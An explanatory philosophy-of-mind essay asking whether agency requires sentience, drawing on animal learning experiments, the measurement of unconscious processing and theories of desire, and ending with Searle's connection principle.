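# Whether sentience is necessary for agency: unconscious motivation and flexible behaviour

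## The question and the terms it turns on

Agency, in its most general sense, is the capacity to act flexibly on representations of goals. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, thirst, relief and pleasure. Humans have both, but whether agency depends on sentience is disputed in philosophy, psychology and the study of animal minds. Some philosophers and scientists hold that a creature can represent a goal, choose between ways of reaching it and learn from the result without feeling anything. Others hold that something must have experiences to really want anything or really act.

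Ants illustrate the disagreement well. Wystrach, Buehlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Aversive and Memory Trace Learning during Route Navigation in Desert Ants*, studied ants whose route led them into an invisible trap. On later trips the ants turned aside before they reached it, because the views they had passed in the few seconds before the fall had become aversive. The detour then became their new route. Ants can also learn to associate a cue with bodily harm. In *Aversive learning of odor–heat associations in ants*, harnessed carpenter ants learned to open their mandibles, an aggressive response to threat, at an odour that had accompanied heat of 75 °C on their hind legs.

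Two descriptions fit the ant's behaviour. One is that the heat hurt the ant and it does not want to be hurt again. The other is that its nervous system now marks certain sights and smells as bad and steers it away from them, and nothing more is happening. If the description without feeling is true, is the ant still pursuing a goal?

Part of the answer depends on how flexible the ant is, and the record there is uneven. All 12 ants in one experiment of *Hard limits to cognitive flexibility* learned to avoid a lemon odour after a single rewarded and a single punished trial, and they chose correctly on every one of the next 12 trials. Yet ants in the same study never learned to avoid a pheromone trail that led to punishment. They learned to ignore the trail, and there the improvement stopped, with their choices no better than chance. (They had also learned to test the drop of liquid before drinking,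 which spared them the bitter quinine and may have left them little reason to learn more.)

### Consciousness and sentience

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. The wording goes back to Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not the subject feels anything. Ned Block drew this distinction in 1995, and many later writers have built on it or disputed it.

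"Sentience" has a broad and a narrow use, and Mason and Lavery (2022) warn in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of the evidence on fish pain, that the two cause confusion. The broad use covers every kind of phenomenal consciousness, including the bare visual experience of a square. The narrow use, which they adopt, covers only felt emotions and sensations with a positive or negative character. The two uses differ in practice because one kind of experience can occur without another. People who cannot feel pain still see, hear and enjoy things, and people blinded by damage to the retina or the visual cortex still feel pain. Evidence about one kind of experience therefore gives little information about another, and a creature could in principle see colours vividly while nothing ever felt good or bad to it. That creature would be sentient in the broad sense but not the narrow one. So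 "agency without sentience" can mean agency without felt good and bad or, more boldly, agency without any experience at all.

Few people in this dispute think that an agent could do without any access, because a goal that was not available to steer behaviour would not function as a goal. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) argues that even a moral agent, one that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility, does not need phenomenal consciousness, but it takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary. The disagreement is over whether access is enough without feeling.

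Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) challenge Block's distinction in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*. They propose that access and phenomenal character are two necessary conditions for consciousness, not two types of it. On this view, a representation that guides behaviour without any felt character is unconscious, whereas Block would call it conscious in one sense but not in another. The proposal affects whether we would call our hypothetical unfeeling ant conscious in any sense, but not whether it is an agent.

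### The argument that agency does not require sentience

A compact version of the case comes from a philosopher and three psychologists, Delon, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Consider the agent in the arthropod*. They were responding to an article that defended the welfare of invertebrates on the ground that many of them may be sentient. Their reply was that sentience is the wrong thing to look for, since agency is enough for moral standing and does not need it. The part of their argument that concerns agency runs roughly as follows:

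1. Agency is a capacity for flexible action based on representations of possible goals.
2. Perception can guide behaviour outside awareness.
3. Basic learning, from which flexible behaviour grows, can take place outside awareness.
4. Processes outside awareness contribute even to complex decisions.
5. Motives can push animals, humans included, towards some things and away from others outside consciousness, and a state can be positive or negative, and move its owner to act, without feeling like anything.
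6. So agency does not require sentience.

They base their account of agency on the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued in 2019 that basic intentional action, driven by internal representations, is sufficient for agency. They also contrast animals with an air bubble rising through water. Physical forces alone determine the bubble's path, whereas Wei, Rafalko and Dyer (2002) provide evidence that honeybees decide among alternatives and learn from what happens.

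The evidence for the claim about perception is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can pick out features of things they deny seeing. For decisions, Delon and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Ap Dijksterhuis on the merits of unconscious thought. For learning, they cite *Machine learning* (1994), by Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor, which is about learning by computers. It may support the remark that autonomous systems learn with no apparent role for sentience, but the claim about human learning is left without a source.

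Delon and colleagues draw on Bechara and Damasio (2005) to describe human motivational systems. On that theory, people weigh options partly by representing the bodily states each option might bring. Delon and colleagues grant that people seem to have conscious access to much of this weighing, but they claim that no part of the system needs feeling in order to work. They cite an earlier commentary by Cook, one of Delon's co-authors, on studying emotion in dogs without concern for feeling. For valence, the positive or negative character of a state, they cite the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who discusses it as a nonconceptual representation of value, meaning one that a creature can have without having the concept of value. They add their own claim, without a citation, that such a state can move a creature to act without feeling like anything.

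Someone can accept all the evidence and still resist the conclusion, because it depends on two assumptions that the commentary does not defend. The first is that faculties that can each work outside awareness can also do so together, in one creature at one time. The second is that working "outside awareness" in a person who is awake and feeling other things is equivalent to working "without sentience" in a creature that never feels anything.

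People on the other side think that experience is part of what makes a mental state the state it is. Semler collects several examples from the debate over whether machines could be moral agents. Friedman and Kahn (1992) held that intentionality requires experiencing psychological states, and Himma (2009) held that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If either claim is right, a creature without experience may make the right movements, but it does not deliberate or aim at anything.

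### What "necessary" can mean

People often drive without being aware of each press of the brake. Semler uses this example to show that action does not always need consciousness, which is hard to dispute for single acts. But the driver is conscious, and very likely paid full attention when learning to brake, so the example does not show that something with no consciousness could be an agent at all. Semler draws the same distinction for moral agency, between having the capacity and exercising it on a particular occasion, and notes that most earlier writers who denied a role for consciousness were discussing the exercise of moral agency.

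The separation matters for nearly every human experiment in this field, since the participants are all conscious people. Mason and Lavery infer that if people can produce a response without a conscious state, the response does not require the standing capacity for consciousness, but they add that "perhaps this is incorrect". They also use the inference more cautiously than Delon and colleagues do. They argue that if people can perform a response while unaware, the same response in a fish is poor evidence that the fish feels pain, but they do not treat it as evidence that the fish feels nothing.

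"Necessary" can also be meant in stronger or weaker senses. Sentience is conceptually necessary for agency if an insentient agent is a contradiction, or at least doesn't fully fit the meaning of "agent". Delon and colleagues deny a claim of this kind when they write that sentience is "not logically necessary" for most animal behaviour. One coherent example, even a hypothetical one, is enough to refute such a claim.

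Sentience might be biologically necessary for agency because of how animals happen to work. Flight does not require feathers in principle, but a pigeon cannot fly without them. Similarly, feeling could be the only means by which actual nervous systems pursue goals flexibly, even if some other mechanism is conceivable. Mason and Lavery report that biologists and psychologists typically assume that phenomenal consciousness has a function and is somehow crucial for flexible, strategic behaviour, though nobody has yet established which behaviours require it. Experiments can test whether sentience is biologically necessary, but thought experiments about possible creatures cannot.

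Necessity can also mean order in time, so that feeling had to come before the pursuit of goals, either in evolution or in a child's development. If goal-directed behaviour turned out to be older than feeling, sentience could not be necessary for it in either of the stronger senses. Finding that feeling came first would show much less, because one thing can come before another without being required for it.

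### What a person can be unaware of

"Unconscious motivation" sounds like one phenomenon. In the experiments, the thing of which people are unaware varies a good deal.

The unconscious element in unconscious motivation may be the stimulus. Experimenters commonly hide a briefly shown image by masking it, which means showing another pattern just before or after it. In studies that Mason and Lavery review, people learned to press a button after masked images linked to winning money and to hold back after masked images linked to losing it, although not every laboratory has repeated the result. The participants know that they are playing for money and presumably care about it, but they are not aware of the images.

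A person may be unaware of the link between an act and its outcome. In another study from the same review, people could adjust the temperature at part of one hand and were told to keep it as steady as possible. The apparatus actually rewarded or punished something else, such as tolerating more and more heat. People learned without realising that there was anything to learn, although they could feel the heat.

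What is unconscious may be the influence of something on behaviour. Thirsty people drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, even when the faces appeared too briefly for them to notice. They presumably felt their thirst throughout, but they were unaware of both the faces and their influence. Someone may also consciously see a smiling face without realising that it made them drink more. In *Studying unconscious processing*, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) call such effects "implicit" and distinguish them from the effects of stimuli that people do not consciously perceive.

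Finally, what is unconscious may be the motive itself, the wanting. The closest case in Mason and Lavery is a study in which people with a past opioid addiction pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing from them. But they were reporting on the drug's effect, and a person can feel nothing from a dose and still feel a wish for it.

An argument that motivation does not require sentience needs cases in which a person is unaware of a motive and does not feel it. Most of the experiments show only that people are unaware of a stimulus. They are still relevant, because a hidden cue that changes how hard someone works has somehow affected the motivational system. But someone who thinks wanting must be felt can accept that the cue was unconscious and hold that the person felt the wanting it caused.

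### How experimenters measure awareness

Nobody can inspect another person's experience, so experimenters rely on stand-ins, which Stockart and colleagues divide into subjective and objective measures.

A subjective measure relies on people's reports of their experience. The experimenter may simply ask "did you see it?" or have people rate what they saw on a scale. *Studying unconscious processing* has 32 authors, most of whom prefer a scale with four steps, from no experience through a brief glimpse and an almost clear image to a clear one. Experimenters can also ask people how confident they are in their answers, and take "I'm merely guessing" as a sign that they had no conscious perception of the stimulus. But people can be sure of an answer for reasons that have little to do with how clearly they saw.

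In an objective measure, participants must choose between answers about the stimulus, such as whether a hidden arrow pointed left or right. With two options, guessing gives 50% correct. Researchers often convert the answers into a score called d′, which measures how well someone tells the options apart, regardless of any bias towards one answer. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell them apart.

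Reports are subject to what the field calls the criterion problem. Suppose two people have the same faint impression of a face. One says "I saw something", and the other, who is reluctant to claim more than she is sure of, says "nothing". The cautious reporter will seem unaware, and any effect of the face on her behaviour will seem unconscious. Trials with no stimulus help somewhat, because they show how readily each person says "yes" when there is nothing to see.

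Forced choice has its own weaknesses. People may score above chance because unconscious processing influenced their guesses, which makes them look aware when they were not. People who were aware may score at chance because they were tired and bored by the end of the session, or because the question was harder than the one that matters. For example, someone who glimpsed a pair of angry eyes may still be unable to say whether the face was a man's or a woman's. Stockart and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of measure, aiming the forced choice at the feature that is supposed to have had the effect, and stating exactly what the participants were unaware of. Researchers have often used far fewer trials to test awareness than to measure the effect of interest, with averages of about 82 and 335 across 12 studies.

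A statistically weak test of awareness tends to miss awareness even when it is present. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a pooled analysis of 67 experiments on a form of visual learning, each of which had failed to find significant awareness of what was learned. The pooled data showed a small but clear degree of awareness (a standardised effect of 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.22). The average test had about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size.

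However, Shanks mainly criticises the seemingly sound practice of dropping participants who turn out to be aware, as some usually do, and analysing the rest. In one widely cited experiment, a tone or a burst of noise warned of a puff of air to the eye, and people learned to blink in advance. Afterwards they answered 17 questions about how the sounds and the puff were related. The researchers classed those with 12 or fewer right answers as unaware, found that this group had learned to blink too, and concluded that the learning could be unconscious.

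The flaw is statistical. Any measured score is a true score plus some error. Choose the people with the lowest awareness scores, and you collect a disproportionate number whose error happened to be negative, people who were somewhat aware and had a bad day on the questionnaire. Their error on the awareness test does not follow them to the other task, where they perform as the partly aware people they are. This is regression to the mean. If both measures are in standard deviations from their averages, the expected performance of someone with awareness score z(Y) is

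z(X) = r × z(Y),

where r is the correlation between the two measures. Shanks simulated 200 participants with a correlation of 0.28. The quarter with the lowest awareness sat about 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness, so the formula puts them only 0.36 below average on performance, and the simulation gave 0.34. Since average performance was well above zero, a group slightly below average still showed a healthy effect. Among simulated participants with awareness scores at or below zero, mean performance was 64 (95% confidence interval 43 to 85), against 101 for the whole sample. On a real priming task, where the units might be milliseconds, that would pass for a substantial unconscious effect. Dropping the individual trials on which people reported seeing something, and keeping the people, runs the same risk.

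It is harder to say how much damage this has done. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, checked the awareness measures in 18 experiments and found that only four met a common standard of reliability. They point out, however, that reliability depends on real differences between people. If everyone in a sample is truly unaware, their scores differ only by noise, and even a good test will look unreliable. They propose using the data to estimate the distribution of effects expected if every apparent unconscious effect came from aware people misclassified as unaware, then testing whether the observed effect is too large to come from that distribution.

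Better methods may not solve the criterion problem. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips expects the disagreement to continue even if everyone follows the recommendations of Stockart and colleagues. When people deny seeing something but still answer correctly, one side will say that they perceived it unconsciously, and the other that they had a weak experience and a strict standard for reporting it. Theories of consciousness disagree on the same point. On some theories, activity confined to the sensory areas of the brain can be conscious without being available for report, while on others it is conscious only once it reaches wider systems. A person who honestly denies feeling any pull towards a reward might therefore feel nothing, or might have a feeling that is not available for report, and deciding between these requires a theory of how feeling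 and report are connected.

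## Tests for flexible, goal-directed behaviour

Animals cannot report their experience in words, so research on animal agency has to rely on behaviour. Learning theorists have good tests for one kind of agency, in which an animal acts because it represents an outcome and currently values it. But people also use the word "agent" for much simpler and much more sophisticated things, and whether agency needs sentience depends a good deal on which of these they mean.

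### Accounts of agency, from bacteria to reflective humans

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) hold that agency requires self-maintaining activity. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, as a cell does by continually rebuilding its membrane. It must also actively shape its exchanges with those surroundings and regulate those exchanges by its own norms, so that things can go well or badly for the system itself and not just for an observer who has a use for it.

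Barandiaran and his co-authors illustrate their conditions for agency with candidates that fail them. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother provides it. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person but serve no norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets every condition. They deliberately leave consciousness out of the definition. They like the concept of agency partly because it allows cognitive scientists to discuss behaving systems without endless arguments over terms such as "conscious being" and "mind". Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, applies the same approach to everything from protocells to humans who act on intentions and reasons.

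In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) requires learning for goal-directed behaviour. He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behaviour is action when thought governs it. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, likes the taste, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. For Dretske, this means that the state now represents red pellets and the pecking is an action.

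Butlin considers this too easy, since a program that learns to label photographs also satisfies it, although its labels have no effect on which photograph comes next. He adds that an agent must be able to behave instrumentally, which includes doing things that bring no immediate reward because they make a later one possible. Many learning systems acquire this ability by storing a value for each act in each situation, written Q(s, a), and correcting it after every step by an amount proportional to

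R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on future reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best act available in the new situation. Suppose a rat takes a turn in a maze and finds no food, so that R = 0, but reaches a junction where the best next move is worth 10. If γ is 0.9 and the rat had valued the turn at 0, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 0 = 9, and the stored value of the turn goes up. Over many runs, turns earlier and earlier on the route to the food gain value in the same way. Feeling is not part of this account, and Butlin says that experiencing emotions does not seem essential to agency.

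However, the rat's stored number tells it that the turn is worth taking without telling it what it will get. Learning theorists call an action goal-directed only if the animal also represents the outcome. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, studied how hunger and thirst control actions of this sort. One can think of the animal as working out the value of each act when it needs it:

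value of act = Σ P(outcome | act) × value of outcome.

If a lever press brings a pellet one time in five, and a pellet is worth 10, a press is worth 2. If the pellet becomes disgusting and its value falls to −10, the calculated value of a press immediately falls to −2. A stored value would stay at 2 until the animal had pressed again and experienced the result.

Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that an animal acts intentionally if its behaviour depends on something like a belief that the act brings about the outcome and something like a desire for that outcome. Their criteria did not include consciousness. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes a similar view, identifying agency with the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, that is, to represent what would happen if one acted differently.

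Philosophers usually require more than this for intentional action. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone acts for a reason when a belief and a desire cause what they do. In a later paper, Butlin argued that learning systems which calculate from represented outcomes already act for reasons. Dung replies in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that the reasons must belong to the agent as a whole. Otherwise, calculations over motor representations in the brain, which the person can neither reflect on nor consciously experience, could make a movement intentional. Davidson's account does not include consciousness, but some philosophers think that an unconscious being cannot act for reasons because beliefs and desires depend on consciousness.

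The most demanding accounts of agency require reflection. Christine Korsgaard, for example, holds that an agent must be able to represent its reasons as reasons. Philosophers often describe this as the ability to endorse one's reasons on reflection or to call them consciously to mind, and the second description makes consciousness part of the definition.

### Five dimensions instead of one threshold

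These accounts look like a ladder, but something can stand on a high rung and miss a lower one. A bacterium maintains itself but may learn nothing, while a game-playing program can learn from reward without maintaining itself at all. Dung therefore replaces the single threshold with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness. At a minimum, this means seeking or maintaining certain states in many different situations, so that attributing goals helps to predict the behaviour. Anything that represents outcomes and their values separately has more of it.
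- Autonomy, which begins with starting one's own behaviour without someone else's prompting and increases with learning.
- Efficacy, or affecting the world without another's help.
- Planning, which requires learning that some things are worth getting because of what they lead to. Dung suggests scrub jays as an example.
- Intentionality, which is acting for reasons. Having beliefs and being able to review one's reasons as reasons is enough for this, though Dung leaves open whether there are other ways of achieving it.

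An agent must be at least minimally goal-directed, but the five dimensions of agency can otherwise vary independently. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lacks efficacy but is high on the other four dimensions. It would be odd to ask whether such a person has more or less agency than a cat. Dung allows such comparisons only when one of the two is at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on some.

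Dung describes all five dimensions without mentioning phenomenal consciousness, so the idea of an unconscious being with the highest score on each involves no contradiction. He says it is an empirical question whether the laws of nature permit such a being.

### Outcome devaluation

Watching an animal doesn't show whether it is acting on a represented outcome or repeating what has been rewarded. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson found a way to tell the difference in rats.

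A hungry rat learns that pressing a lever brings sugar pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, lets the rat eat some pellets, and injects it with a drug that makes it ill. After a few pairings, the rat stops eating the pellets. A control rat gets the same pellets and injections, but at separate times, so it has been just as ill but still eats the pellets. The experimenter then returns the lever and counts how often each rat presses it when pressing brings no pellets.

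The absence of pellets matters because, if they arrived, the rat could learn at the lever that pressing now leads to something nasty, and even a blind tendency to press would weaken. Without them, the rat can hold back only by combining two things it learned on different occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Moderately trained rats do press less than the controls. Experimenters can also lower a food's value more gently by letting the animal eat its fill before the test.

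However, a drop in pressing doesn't by itself prove that the action was goal-directed. In *Reward-guided learning beyond dopamine in the nucleus accumbens*, Yin, Ostlund and Balleine (2008) point out that some Pavlovian responses also decline when the food is devalued. An animal makes a Pavlovian response to a signal because the signal predicts something, regardless of what the response achieves. A rat might approach and touch a lever only because the lever has become a sign of food, and lose interest in it when the food becomes revolting.

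An experiment by Sheffield in 1965 shows how little the consequences of a behaviour can affect it. A tone told dogs that food was coming, but if a dog salivated during the tone, it got no food on that trial. If the dogs had been salivating in order to get food, they should have stopped. Instead, they began to salivate and carried on through more than 800 pairings of tone and food, losing most of the food they could have had. In a similar experiment by Hershberger in 1986, chicks mostly kept chasing a food bowl that moved away when they ran towards it and came closer when they ran away.

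Yin and colleagues are therefore wary of experiments in which animals only move around, including most maze experiments, because a cue associated with reward may draw an animal to the right place. The same caution applies to the ants that detoured around an invisible trap. An ant that veers away from aversive views will take the detour whether or not it represents the fall.

### Contingency

To separate goal-directed actions from Pavlovian responses, researchers change how much difference the act makes. A standard measure of this is

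ΔP = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act).

Suppose a session is divided into short intervals, and the rat presses in 100 of them and does something else in another 100. Pellets arrive in 20 of the intervals with a press and in none of the others, so ΔP = 0.20 − 0 = 0.20. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets in the intervals without a press. If 10 of those intervals bring a pellet, ΔP falls to 0.10. If 20 do, it falls to 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, but pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. A rat whose pressing depends on its consequences should press less.

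A rat might also press a lever less because it is full or busy eating. Researchers can rule this out by training the rat on two actions that earn different foods, then giving it only one of those foods for free. If the rat mainly cuts back on the action that used to earn the free food, general fullness cannot be the reason.

Yin and colleagues require a goal-directed action to pass both tests, and classify behaviour as follows:

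| Behaviour | Falls when the outcome loses value? | Depends on the link between signal and outcome? | Depends on the link between act and outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory Pavlovian response, such as approaching food | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goal-directed action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Habit | No | Probably not | Probably not |

They had no data for the two entries marked "probably not". Brain damage can also impair one of the two abilities behind goal-directed action while sparing the other. Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, became less sensitive to devaluation but could still detect that an action no longer made a difference.

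An animal may need less understanding to pass these tests than it seems to. A rat could represent that pellets tend to follow presses, and use this to decide what to do, without having any idea of itself as the cause. Some researchers treat an animal that adjusts to devaluation as though it grasps that its action causes the outcome. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object that this takes for granted that animals understand their own acts as interventions in the world.

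### From action to habit

With enough practice, behaviour can stop depending on the value of its outcome. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) describes rats with limited training as normally goal-directed, while overtraining on the same response produces habits that are no longer voluntary. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues likewise found that rats' sensitivity to a change in the value of food depended on how much training they had had. If our rat goes through many more sessions before the pellets make it ill, it may press the lever in the final test about as often as the control rat does, even though the lever no longer delivers pellets and the rat would refuse them.

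Dickinson explains this with the same comparison as ΔP. Early on, the rat sometimes presses and sometimes doesn't, so it learns what happens in each case. Once it presses at a high and steady rate, it rarely experiences getting nothing when it doesn't press. It then has little evidence that pressing makes a difference, and its representation of the link between pressing and the outcome fades. The lever alone can then trigger the press.

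As this explanation suggests, overtraining doesn't always produce habits. Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues trained rats on schedules where reward depended on the number of presses, so pressing faster earned more. Goal-directed control persisted and even appeared to grow. A habit is also not the same as a fluent routine. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Garr and Delamater gave rats either 20 or 60 days of practice at a sequence of actions, and both groups were equally goal-directed on an overall measure.

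An animal acting out of habit has presumably not stopped feeling. An overtrained rat still gets hungry and, if rats can feel disgust, still finds the pellets disgusting. So feeling is not sufficient to make a particular act goal-directed, but this doesn't tell us whether it is necessary.

### Hard cases

An air bubble rising through water is not an agent on any of these accounts. A thermostat is a harder case, because it keeps a room at 20 °C despite open windows and cold nights, and it has an internal state that tracks the temperature and switches on the heating. Butlin does not count it as an agent because it has learned nothing. Barandiaran and colleagues would object instead that someone else sets the 20 °C norm and that the thermostat does not keep itself in existence by maintaining it. But on Dung's lowest standard, where a system has goals if attributing them helps to predict what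 it does, it seems reasonable to count a thermostat as an agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues use a bacterium climbing a chemical gradient as their model agent. They note that an observer sees it travelling through space towards food, but the bacterium detects only a concentration that rises or falls over time and changes how its flagella turn. It has no information about where it is or how far it has moved, so it is hard to say that it represents a goal. If its response is entirely inherited, it also fails Dretske's learning condition, although under Butlin's broadest wording a suitable history of natural selection might give something goals.

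The digger wasp is the traditional example of behaviour that looks intelligent until someone interferes with it. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, then comes out and pulls it in. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away during one wasp's inspection. She brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, and she did this each time he moved the cricket, about forty times. Her routine makes sense as a series of means to an end, but Dung, following Butlin, counts such a series as planning only if the animal has learned how its steps lead to the result. Fabre also reported that wasps from another colony gave up the inspection after two or three repetitions and pulled the cricket straight in. Retellings usually omit this finding, which the philosopher Fred Keijzer drew attention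 to in 2013. It shows some flexibility, but it doesn't show whether the wasps represented the stored cricket as a goal.

Honeybees learn from reward, and Delon and colleagues use their choices as evidence that they pursue goals flexibly. But a bee can choose between alternatives without representing an outcome. If blue flowers have been more rewarding than yellow ones, a stored value for each colour is enough to make her choose blue. To test whether she acts on a represented outcome, an experimenter would have to give her an aversion to the blue flowers' nectar somewhere else, then see which colour she visits before she has tasted anything at the flowers again. Even impressive navigation can have a simple basis. Barandiaran and colleagues cite Cartwright and Collett's proposal that a bee finds her way back to the hive by restoring a sequence of remembered views.

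The detours taken by *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, are harder to explain in this way. In experiments Tarsitano and Jackson published in 1997, a spider on a raised platform could see prey and two routes, only one of which led all the way to it. The spider had to climb down to take either route and could lose sight of the prey as it walked. The spiders chose the complete route more often than the broken one. Attraction to visible prey can't explain this, because the correct route could begin by leading away from the prey. The spider apparently keeps some representation of where it is going. It could still be using a fairly simple rule, such as visually tracing the supports back from the prey and heading for the start of the unbroken line. The experiments also didn't test whether the spider would abandon the hunt if that kind of prey had since made it ill.

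### Whether the definitions settle the matter in advance

If bacteria are agents and feel nothing, then agency without sentience is common. Critics can fairly object that this makes the question trivial. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that their account is stricter than it looks, since it excludes robots whose individuality and norms come entirely from their makers. But that doesn't really meet the objection, because anyone who thinks agency needs sentience is thinking about creatures that want things and choose between them. Their view doesn't depend on whether bacteria are agents, and neither does the argument of Delon and colleagues, which is about flexible action on represented goals.

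More demanding accounts can be criticised for settling the question by definition. If a reason counts only when the agent can consciously call it to mind, then agency requires consciousness whatever anyone discovers about wasps or rats. Dung avoids this by requiring the ability to represent, review and revise one's reasons, whether or not any of this is felt. He leaves consciousness out because it is so hard to investigate that including it would make every claim about agency as contestable as claims about consciousness, and because a separate concept of agency can explain differences that consciousness does not.

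These are good grounds for a choice of terms, but they don't show that anything could review its reasons without experience, and Dung says this remains open. People who think, like Himma, that deliberation requires consciousness will reply that Dung has described an imitation of deliberation. They then need to say what experience adds to representing and revising reasons, or their claim is only a definition too.

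Learning theorists' definition of goal-directed action is a better basis for debating whether agency requires sentience. It excludes the thermostat, the bacterium and even the overtrained rat on grounds unrelated to feeling, and experiments can detect the behaviour that meets it. Someone who believes that feeling is necessary can then make a substantive claim, for instance that animals use feeling to find out what an outcome is worth.

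One finding about how hunger affects rats' behaviour can be explained with or without feelings. Dickinson and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry, without delivering any pellets. The change in hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets while they weren't hungry. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, meaning that a rat must encounter the food while less hungry before the food's new value can guide its actions. Perhaps the rat discovers that a pellet is less pleasant on a full stomach. But a system that felt nothing would press in the same way if it updated the food's stored value whenever it ate while full.

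## Whether wanting has to be felt

Even if a system that felt nothing would press the lever just as a rat does, someone could still say that only the rat wants pellets. Whether they would be right depends on what a desire is.

### What desires do and how they feel

Most analytic philosophers define a desire by what it does. Someone who wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen tends to go to the kitchen. If she believes the coffee is in the car, the same desire tends to lead her to go to the car. This functional theory defines a desire, without mentioning feeling, as a state that combines with beliefs to produce behaviour suited to getting the desired thing.

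A good argument for the theory comes from Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?* A belief and a desire can have the same content, for example that the door is shut, so something else must make one a belief and the other a desire. Fodor and Lepore say the difference is in how the person uses the content. Someone who believes that the door is shut acts on that assumption, while someone who desires it acts to shut the door. They also think that a doubt that worked exactly like a conviction would be a conviction. Colour experiences are often supposed to be different, because philosophers think two people could have swapped experiences, one seeing red where the other sees green, with no difference in behaviour. If desires are like doubt and conviction in this respect, their feel isn't what makes them desires.

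Many desires also seem to have no feel. Semler imagines a teacher, Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard. Wanting it need not feel like anything to her, and the same may be true of her further desire to share what she knows.

According to pleasure-based theories, wanting something involves enjoying it or the prospect of it. Two imaginary cases make this view attractive. In 1993 Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't do it to hear anything. His disposition combines with his beliefs about knobs and switches just as a desire should, but it seems odd to say that he wants the radios on in the way that a thirsty person wants a drink. A year later Galen Strawson described the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who cannot act and are not disposed to act. They follow the weather closely, hope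 for sun and are disappointed when it rains. They seem to have desires that play no part in producing action.

However, the radio man lacks more than a feeling. He also sees nothing good in a radio being on, which was Quinn's own diagnosis, and a functional theorist could require that a desire include some evaluation of the outcome. The Weather Watchers are a harder case for the functional theory because their desires consist of little besides feeling. But they suggest only that feeling can be enough for desire, whereas the view that an unfeeling creature cannot want anything requires feeling to be necessary.

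Semler also reports a standard objection to pleasure-based theories. If getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire, because causes are distinct from their effects. A defender could answer that the desire is the disposition to feel pleasure, which exists before the pleasure. This answer has the advantage of allowing desires that nobody is feeling at the moment.

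### Desires that last while we think of something else

Mogensen (2024) mentions in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* that he wants to take a holiday in the Seychelles and to finish reading Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. These desires rarely cross his mind, but the natural view is that he has had them all along. So a desire can exist without affecting what its owner is experiencing at the time.

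Both theories can explain this. A functional theorist can say that Mogensen is disposed all along to book a cheap flight if one comes up, and a pleasure theorist can say that he is disposed all along to feel pleasure at the thought of the beach. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard, but it would not be fragile if it could not break. Likewise, a creature with no experience could not be disposed to feel pleasure, so if the pleasure theorist is right, the example does not support the idea that such a creature could want a holiday.

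The unconscious states that cognitive science postulates do not settle whether wanting has to be felt either. Fodor and Lepore accept unconscious knowledge of grammar, but point out that all such states belong to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. Cognitive science does not require what they call "intentional zombies", creatures that have thoughts and desires but could never have a conscious state, and they find it plausible that no such creature could exist.

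### Searle's connection principle

In 1990 John Searle argued that a state cannot be mental unless it could, in principle, become conscious. He called this the connection principle. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, quotes most of Searle's steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Some things really represent, while others only behave as if they did. A plant that turns towards the window behaves as if it wanted light. Only real representation is mental.
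2. Real representation always presents its object under some aspect. A person can want water without wanting H₂O, if she has never heard of H₂O, even though they are the same stuff.
3. Facts about behaviour and brain activity don't fully settle which aspect it is.
4. While a state is unconscious, nothing is there except brain activity.
5. So an unconscious state can have an aspect, and be mental, only because it is brain activity that could cause a conscious thought with that aspect.

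A person asleep still believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because her brain can produce the conscious thought when she wakes. The processes that regulate her heartbeat could never become conscious, so they are not mental. A creature with no capacity for experience would only act as if it wanted things, however clever its behaviour.

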